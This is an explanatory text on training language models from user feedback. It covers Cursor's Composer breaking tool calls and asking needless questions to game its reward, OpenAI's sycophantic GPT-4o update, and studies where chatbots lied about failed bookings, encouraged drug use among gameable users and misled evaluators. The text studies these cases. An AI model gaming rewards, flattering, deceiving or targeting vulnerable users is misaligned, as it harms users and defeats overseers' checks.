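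Over five months, the accept rate among Tencent's own developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of their code written by the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among outside users, the accept rate was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with Echo, while the model's share of the code was 36.1% with the earlier model and 40.6% with Echo. In both groups the accept rate rose much more than the model's share of the code, possibly because the training data favoured suggestions short enough to check in seconds and included examples where the right response was no suggestion. The internal figures also cover months of changes to the data pipeline, so they don't measure the effect of users' edits alone.

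The models that clean the data can also add errors. The teacher may cut a correction in the wrong place. A checking model also discards examples where it predicts code and the programmer wrote none, or the reverse. This removes accidents, but it may also remove cases where the programmer had information that the checking model lacked. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code can be a quick hack instead of a good solution. They tested single suggestions, not agents, and leave it to future work to find which suggestion contributed to the final code over days or weeks.

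Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, skip the extraction and train on the comment as written. They place the comment before the request and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it. The model learns what kind of answer receives "correct but wordy" and what kind receives "clear and correct". Developers then put a favourable comment before each new request. In a second stage, the model writes answers under favourable comments, receives new comments on them, and trains on those answers and comments.

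In theory, the first stage makes the probability of an answer proportional to

(its original probability) × (the chance that it would receive this comment).

If the comment is just "yes", this is the same as imitating only the approved answers, so any advantage has to come from additional information in the comments.

On five sets of maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 27.0% before training, 38.4% after GRPO and 38.7% after both stages of the new method. The model had learned what the comments meant, since on one set it solved 68.5% of problems when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given a damning one. But GPT-5-nano, a language model, wrote all the comments. When it imitated the vague style of ordinary users instead of professional reviewers, accuracy fell by 2.5 points in a comparison with slightly different settings. Real users' comments may be even less reliable.

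Here the model being trained also interprets the comments, so it can exaggerate what they ask for. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length. The method also doesn't identify which step a comment refers to. The programmer's complaint about invoices would come before all 40 turns, and the model would have to learn from many examples that it concerned only one of them.

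### Fewer verdicts on finished work

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They predict feedback will become less frequent but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit.

Clearer verdicts can make up for only a limited drop in their number. In an earlier example, users approved 60% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. If they approved 90% of good finished work and 5% of bad, the difference would be 85 points. The number of verdicts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so each new verdict would provide about as much information as three old ones. Even a perfect verdict would provide only about as much as four. One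 verdict on a 40-turn task would therefore provide less information than verdicts on ten four-turn tasks, and it would cover ten times as many turns as each of them.

The comparison changes when users' mistakes are systematic. If programmers consistently approve edits that look tidy but break the invoices, one verdict from someone who has run the shop for a day is more informative than any number of quick approvals.

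But finished work can be harder to judge. A programmer can check a one-line edit in seconds, whereas the result of 40 turns may span a dozen files, and many users will read only the summary. Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. By that standard, the programmer's opinion of the tax calculation is useful immediately, but their opinion of the whole change is useful only after the invoices have gone out.

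Another drawback of waiting is that the model keeps changing. New versions of Composer come out as often as every five hours, so a reaction that arrives a day later may concern a model that is already four or five versions old. It therefore makes sense to keep using quick signals for faults that users can see at once, such as a deleted line, and to reserve slower reactions for judging whether the finished work proved sound.

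## Reward hacking in deployed assistants

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without serving the purpose the reward stands for. Two companies have described cases in deployed products. Cursor's coding agent Composer exploited gaps in the rules that turned users' reactions into rewards. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to its chat model GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering.

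Cursor's error was in its scoring rules, which gave some of Composer's work the wrong score even though users may have judged that work correctly. With ChatGPT, the problem was the feedback itself. Users did approve of flattering answers, much as users of Meta's chatbot put hearts on its "Sending Love" farewells, so OpenAI could have counted every thumbs-up correctly and still trained the model to flatter.

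### What Cursor measured

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues published an account of training Composer on live users. Cursor derives part of the reward from the agent's edits and judges the result by whether those edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. Composer 1.5 improved by 2% to 3% on these two measures, which are probably close to what the training rewarded. The gains therefore show that the training worked as designed, but they are weaker evidence that the code was better.

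### Broken tool calls

An agent reads a file or runs a command by writing a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format. A call in the wrong format is invalid and does nothing. When training its Composer model, Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward.

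Invented numbers show the incentive. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

A discarded example counts as 0, so the broken call is the better choice. The same holds for any task with less than a 50% chance of success.

The exploit doesn't require a plan, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately. Examples with broken calls are discarded and change no weights, so training never rewards a broken call directly. But training does lower the probability of honest attempts at hard tasks, because most of those attempts fail. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely.

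A good baseline would have removed most of this pressure. With a baseline of −0.6 for these tasks, a success would have an advantage of +1.6 and a failure −0.4, and the average advantage over honest attempts would be zero. The pressure remains if the baseline averages easy and hard tasks together.

The problem would not have been visible in the reward. Suppose users bring 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones.

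| Behaviour on hard tasks | Tasks counted | Successes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes an honest attempt | 200 | 110 | +0.10 |
| Breaks the call on 80 of the 100 | 120 | 94 | +0.57 |

The average reward rises more than fivefold while the agent completes 16 fewer tasks.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. The size of the penalty matters. If a broken call gets a reward of −1, an honest attempt with an expected reward of −0.6 is the better choice again. If it gets −0.5, breaking the call still has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any task with less than a 25% chance of success.

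This fix doesn't reward the agent for admitting that a task is too hard. OpenAI worked on that problem separately by giving its reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for saying so, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, graders classed 17% of its responses as deceptive, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3.

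### Questions instead of edits

Composer's second exploit was to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply.

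They don't explain the quirk, but a reward that doesn't penalize questions would have this effect. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. If the user would keep an edit 40% of the time, making it has an expected reward of −0.2, so the agent asks a question instead. If the answer raises the chance to 45%, the expected reward is still −0.1, so the agent asks another question. It keeps asking as long as the expected reward for an edit is below 0.

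Subtracting 0.25 from the reward for each question would change this. If an answer raised the chance only to 45%, the agent would now do better to make the edit without asking. Asking would still be worthwhile if the answer raised the chance to 70%, because the edit would then earn +0.4 on average.

Cursor's code-suggestion model has a similar reward, in which showing nothing earns 0, but there the company wants the model to hold back. A missing suggestion barely inconveniences a programmer, whereas someone who asks an agent to change code and gets a question instead has to stop and answer it, and still doesn't have the change.

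The exploit can also raise the figure that Cursor reports, the share of edits that persist. Suppose 60 of 100 requests need a safe edit, which users keep 90% of the time, and 40 need a risky one, which they keep 40% of the time. An agent that edits every time makes 100 edits, of which users keep 70. If it asks questions in place of 30 risky edits and never returns to them, it makes 70 edits, of which users keep 58. The share that persists rises from 70% to 83%, but users get 12 fewer useful edits. A rise in persistence is therefore an improvement only if the agent still edits as often as before.

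Cursor's staff caught the problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code. They then changed the reward function until the edit rate was stable.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also easier to catch. The risk is bigger because the model can exploit any step between the user's action and the final reward. Hacking is easier to catch, they say, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore reveals a flaw in the training system, much as a bug report would.

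Simulated training produces its own hacks. Cursor found that creating synthetic tasks at scale led to unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward. Live training takes place in real use, so there is no fake environment to detect.

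But Composer's two exploits are poor support for the claim. A user whose task ended in a broken call could see the failure and complain, but Cursor had discarded the example, so the complaint could not affect training. Users could also see the unnecessary questions, and some were presumably annoyed. Their annoyance didn't stop the trend, which Cursor had to discover through its own monitoring.

Real users make reward hacking harder when they notice the failure and react in a way that lowers the reward. This will probably happen if an agent falsely claims to have fixed a visible bug, but it may not if the agent writes an averaging function that crashes on an empty list, since the user may never run it on one.

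Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is true, but the reward often fails to capture what users want, which is why reward hacking is a problem. Their argument also leaves out that, during live training, customers have to put up with each exploit until someone fixes it.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The main events of the April 2025 update took little more than a week. The internal names in the table come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

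| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the version known internally as GG |
| 24–25 April | The new version, HH, goes out to all users |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that HH is not behaving as it should and changes its standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of its mistakes |

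According to OpenAI, HH flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious examples. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

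### How the reward shifted

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

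Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, while the flattering answer scores 0.4 higher on each of two new signals.

| Weights | Lead of the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Primary reward only | +0.20 |
| Primary 0.8, one new signal 0.2 | +0.08 |
| Primary 0.6, both new signals 0.2 each | −0.04 |

Training still favours the plain answer when either new signal is added alone, but it favours flattery when both are added. OpenAI says it often tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them in one model, so it also has to test the combination for sycophancy. Its release process had no such test in April.

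### Why the checks before release failed

OpenAI tested its candidates on a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The candidate called HH stood out, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

This test could not have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal was raising. Users who approve of flattery in training data will also approve of it in a live test. Recruiting more users would only have made HH's win more certain, as in the earlier error model, where a polished style won more approval despite worse answers.

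OpenAI also ran tests that didn't rely on users' approval. Its fixed test sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and HH generally did well on them. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

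OpenAI says that some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and had concerns about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the newspaper that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said that the team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had favourable numbers and released the model despite the testers' impressions. It later said that this was the wrong decision.

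Complaints spread immediately after the release. They came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't prove that the average user disliked HH, and the small test had suggested that the average user liked it. One possible explanation for the difference is that flattery works better in private. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may be pleased, but will be less pleased after seeing strangers' joke proposals get the same praise.

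### How much the thumbs contributed

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. The company says only that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and that this "likely" amplified the shift. News reports linked the shift to user feedback more firmly. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) says the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

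Other factors may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI has seen memory make it worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that had unintended effects.

It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, mentions them as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models. Its longer account describes them as an additional reward signal in this update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had used the ratings as a reward signal, since it had been collecting them for years. Both OpenAI accounts could be true if the company had previously used the ratings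 in some other way.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version, GG, among them. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, something else must have made GG sycophantic.

The most direct test would be to train the same update again without the thumbs signal and compare the two models. OpenAI has not published such a test, but while investigating a different habit it later published a kind of check that takes less compute. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same task that did not. A reward for following ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with these words higher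 in 76.2% of the datasets.

The same method could show whether the thumbs reward scored flattering answers above plain ones, and by how much, but not how strongly the model would respond to that reward when the other rewards opposed it.

Rewards that aren't based on users' votes can also cause such surprises. The goblin habit came from the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI applied only when that personality was active, yet the habit spread to conversations without it. Users complained in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to look for verbal tics, but the company took several months to trace the cause.

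### What OpenAI did next

Restoring GG removed the most extreme behaviour, but Altman's remark also covers GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for conversations that went on for weeks or months. A collection of cases also can't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis.

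OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try new versions early.

OpenAI's statements about user feedback are less specific. In the first one, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company has "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It doesn't say what changed, or whether thumbs still serve as a reward. It also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. HH had won on daily return rate, so tracking return rates offers little protection against flattery. Asking people a month later whether the advice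 had worked would be a better check.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward.

| Model | Sycophancy score on a fixed test (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

A measurement on real traffic is more convincing than a fixed test, which is likely to favour a model whose training rewarded a similar score. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy, and a model could learn to avoid obvious sycophancy but keep a subtler kind.

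OpenAI also still uses user reactions to train the component that decides which version of GPT-5 answers a message. This component trains continuously on signals that include how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Including correctness should help limit reward hacking, and choosing between models leaves less room for flattery than writing the answer.

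Georgetown Law complained in a July 2025 brief that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them. The GPT-5 figures, which came out a week later, address only part of this complaint. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix for the problem, and the Georgetown brief cites the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo's view that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

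Commercial pressure makes sycophancy harder to reduce. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by adding small touches such as "Good question". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

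In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users still thought ChatGPT's flattery was as bad as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but five are too few to settle the matter. A month later, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* described OpenAI as putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

### How the problems came to light

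| Problem | What revealed it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's broken calls | Cursor doesn't say | The reward, which left them out |
| Composer's questions | Monitoring of how often it edited code | The reward, which didn't charge for them |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Testers' doubts, then public complaints | Thumbs, preferences, return visits and fixed tests |

OpenAI had a warning before the release and acted about two days after it. Cursor doesn't say how long the broken calls went unnoticed, but its training cycle takes five hours, so a corrected rule could start to take effect the same day.

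The two problems differed more in how hard they were to fix than in how long they took to detect. Once Cursor knew that it was discarding broken calls, the correction was obvious. OpenAI could withdraw HH in a day, but it took more than three months to release a default model that scored much lower on sycophancy. Counting the thumbs-up differently would not have been enough, because users really did like the answers. OpenAI needed a separate judgment of whether an answer was sycophantic.

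## Learned deception and targeting of susceptible users

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model, but it couldn't rerun the release with different users to find out what their feedback had taught it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment by training chatbots on simulated users' approval and controlling how many of those users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbots learned to win approval by flattering, misleading or harming users, which the researchers call *feedback gaming*.

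### How the training worked

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters and ordinary safety training. A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. In each round the chatbot held 160 conversations, and the researchers used the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up examples and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down examples. They chose the extremes because real users rate only occasionally, and the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to do the same. They then trained the chatbot on these examples with KTO and started the next round with the updated chatbot, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

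The conversations covered four settings. They began from about 128,000 openings, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice and could not succeed by memorising answers.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking help | News that the booking had gone through | To hide failures, or steer the user away from booking |
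| Advice on actions | A good experience after trying something harmful | To play down the risks so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost all cases, apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked for reassurance about taking medicines from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

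Dropping the thumbs-down examples didn't prevent this. An earlier version of the experiment trained the model to imitate only the best-rated conversations and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### A booking that never happened

The booking setting shows most clearly why deception was rewarded. One conversation opens with a user who wants three tickets to a musical as an anniversary present for their parents. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns a database error and an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The user sees only the chatbot's messages. The ratings below are invented.

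| The chatbot's reply | Rating in the conversation | Rating on the day of the show |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the tickets are booked | 9 | 1 |
| Asks whether the parents would really enjoy the show | 6 | 4 |
| Says that the booking failed | 3 | 7 |

The user's rating is sensible given what they know, but training uses only ratings from the conversation, so it favours the lie. Kongsilp's simulated customers similarly thanked an agent for failures, but that agent was already making the mistakes and the judge only selected them. Here, repeated training caused a chatbot that had rarely lied about bookings to do so regularly.

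The chatbot could learn this without planning it. Its replies vary at random, and an occasional false confirmation is enough to put a conversation in the top ten. The next version then gives more false confirmations. The chatbot also learned to ask the question in the second row, and it sometimes acted as if it had never called the tool, for example by asking for more details.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

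It is implausible that every user in therapy talk would reward encouragement to keep gambling, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. *Gameable* users approved of harmful encouragement, and the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes on each user, describing gameable users as easily persuaded or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

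Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. An example with made-up ratings shows why this maximises the average reward.

| Behaviour | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Always encourages the habit | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
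| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting can drive training even though it raises the average rating by only 0.1. A round of 160 conversations includes about three gameable users. If the chatbot encourages them, their ratings of 9 can put all three conversations in the top ten, so 2% of the users would supply 30% of the thumbs-up examples. If it gives them sound advice, their ratings of 4 can put the same conversations in the bottom ten. Real thumbs buttons may have a similar effect, since people are more likely to press them when they feel strongly.

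Removing the word "gullible" from the notes would not solve the problem. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first. In another test, all conversations opened identically, so the chatbot could learn a user's type only from what followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of those with other users.

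### Why average scores miss the harm

If a chatbot encourages harmful habits in 90% of its conversations with the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, those conversations make up 1.8% of the total. An employee who reads 50 conversations at random has about a 40% chance of finding none. Public complaints would help less than they did with GPT-4o, whose flattery almost anyone could see, because someone who likes being told to keep gambling has little reason to complain and a journalist who tries the same chatbot gets sensible advice.

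Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In one sycophancy test, quiz questions include the user's guess. In the other, the user asks for feedback on poems, arguments and maths solutions that they say they like or dislike. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every simulated user was gameable. When only 2% of the therapy chatbot's simulated users were gameable, its scores did not differ from the original model's.

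These tests contain no one who resembles a gameable therapy user, so the chatbot has no cue to behave badly. However, the learned behaviour did spread beyond the training topics. A chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied consistently about failed bookings, despite having no training on bookings. The benchmarks were therefore a poor check even on behaviour that spread. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations from the training distribution, which usually only the company doing the training can do.

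### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried mixing safety training into every round. They used two public datasets in which annotators had compared answers, and split each pair into a positive and a negative example for KTO. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in therapy talk fell very little. Scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests did improve, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

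The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple question about harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale on which they removed anything rated above 2. They also tried keeping the flagged conversations as negative examples instead of removing them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the features that helped did not add up when combined.

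In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings but made it more likely to talk users out of booking. The invented ratings above show why. If a filter removes every false confirmation, the best-rated remaining reply asks whether the parents would enjoy the show. It gets a 6, while admitting the failure still gets a 3. The judge missed these conversations even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

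In therapy talk and politics, filtering failed in a different way. The judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, and the rest were much milder, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases. This can happen because the examples that pass a filter can still reward behavior that moves closer to the filter's threshold for harm.

### The reasons the chatbot wrote down

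To test whether developers could catch feedback gaming by reading a model's reasoning, Williams and colleagues had a therapy chatbot write private notes before answering. The chatbot had been trained with users of whom 10% were gameable. In one test, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days wondered whether a small dose would help him get through his shifts. When his profile described him as willing to examine his addiction, the chatbot weighed the dangers of a relapse in its notes and discouraged the dose in its answer. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote in its notes that he needed the drug to keep his job, and it told him to take it.

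The chatbot had not been trained to write such notes, but in them it almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user. The researchers call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, by analogy with people who come up with arguments for what they already want to do. A monitor that searched the notes only for openly bad intentions would miss most of these cases.

The notes are weaker evidence about what caused the answers. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its output. They also used what they call a very extreme prompt, which told the chatbot to keep asking itself why it had its goals. That prompt may have produced some of the elaborate justification.

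### What simulated users can establish

Williams and colleagues built the incentive into each setting. The booking tool always fails, and users who follow harmful advice enjoy the result, which the researchers call unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does. The experiments support that limited claim well, especially because the training had to overcome the model's existing safety training.

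The simulated users are a more serious weakness. *PRISM-X* (2026) finds that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real people were less so. Simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had an answer to respond to, whereas real people changed only gently. This matters most for bookings and advice on actions, where the simulator also wrote the user's later messages. If it accepted the chatbot's suggestions too readily, the experiments exaggerated how well manipulation works.

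The targeting result partly answers this objection, because targeting requires only a small minority of real users to behave like the simulated ones. No one knows how large that minority is. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of ordinary conversations with Claude, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a major personal crisis. This is a sixth of the 2% in the experiment, but still over 3,000 in every million conversations. The share of users who would reward harmful advice could be lower or higher, since some vulnerable users may not reward it and some other users may.

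Another objection is that results from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 are weak evidence about current systems. Williams and colleagues found the same behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and argue that better training methods would make manipulation more effective. When they tried longer conversations, of up to ten turns, training was so unstable that harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They reasonably attribute this to the training method, but their prediction about better methods remains untested.

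They didn't test real users because repeatedly releasing such models would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, one of them from the company behind Chai. This may point to feedback training as a cause, but companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users.

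### Larger models can be safer or more harmful

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the four settings, leaving out bookings. They trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO instead of KTO, and made half of the simulated users gameable. They mainly measured how much more harmful a model's answers to gameable users were than its answers to other users. The table shows how this gap correlated with model size.

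| Setting | Rank correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Advice on actions | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer in therapy talk and more harmful in the other two settings. To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was alone enough to remove the link between size and harm. The results came close to those for therapy talk only when the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and the two groups no longer differed in writing style. This is probably because larger models respond more cautiously to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting when a user is seeking approval.

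In therapy conversations, safety training rather than size itself protected models from learning harmful targeting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without this training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no harmful targeting.

The training method may matter too. GRPO samples five answers per prompt, so a model can learn a harmful answer only if it sometimes produces one for that user. The KTO experiment selected the ten best-rated of 160 conversations, which makes it easier for a rare harmful answer to enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that this difference gives GRPO a safety buffer, although they didn't compare the two methods directly.

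The buffer can fail without warning. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no extra harm to gameable users for the first half of training, but then its harm rose sharply and overtook that of two smaller models. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test run before training predicted this for advice on actions (a correlation of −0.87 between safer scores and later harm), but not for therapy talk. The study tests more models than the original did, but not more advanced ones, since none is newer than spring 2024.

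### Evaluators approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested trained models on real people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice, and a reward model scored the response. In the other, the model wrote a short program and was rewarded if the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

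The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the code. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each piece of code, and they earned more money for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
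|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model specific to the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the share of correct outputs (*q* in the earlier error model) but raised the chance that people approve a bad answer (*a*). In the first setting, evaluators judged the trained model's outputs wrongly 58.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

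The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

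A later check of the code casts doubt on part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include the story. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the only way to earn more reward was to make its answers sound more convincing.

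When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the original truncated stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the setting with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Truncation was less severe in the programming task, where it affected about a third of the prompts, and they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

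*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncating long inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check a long text.

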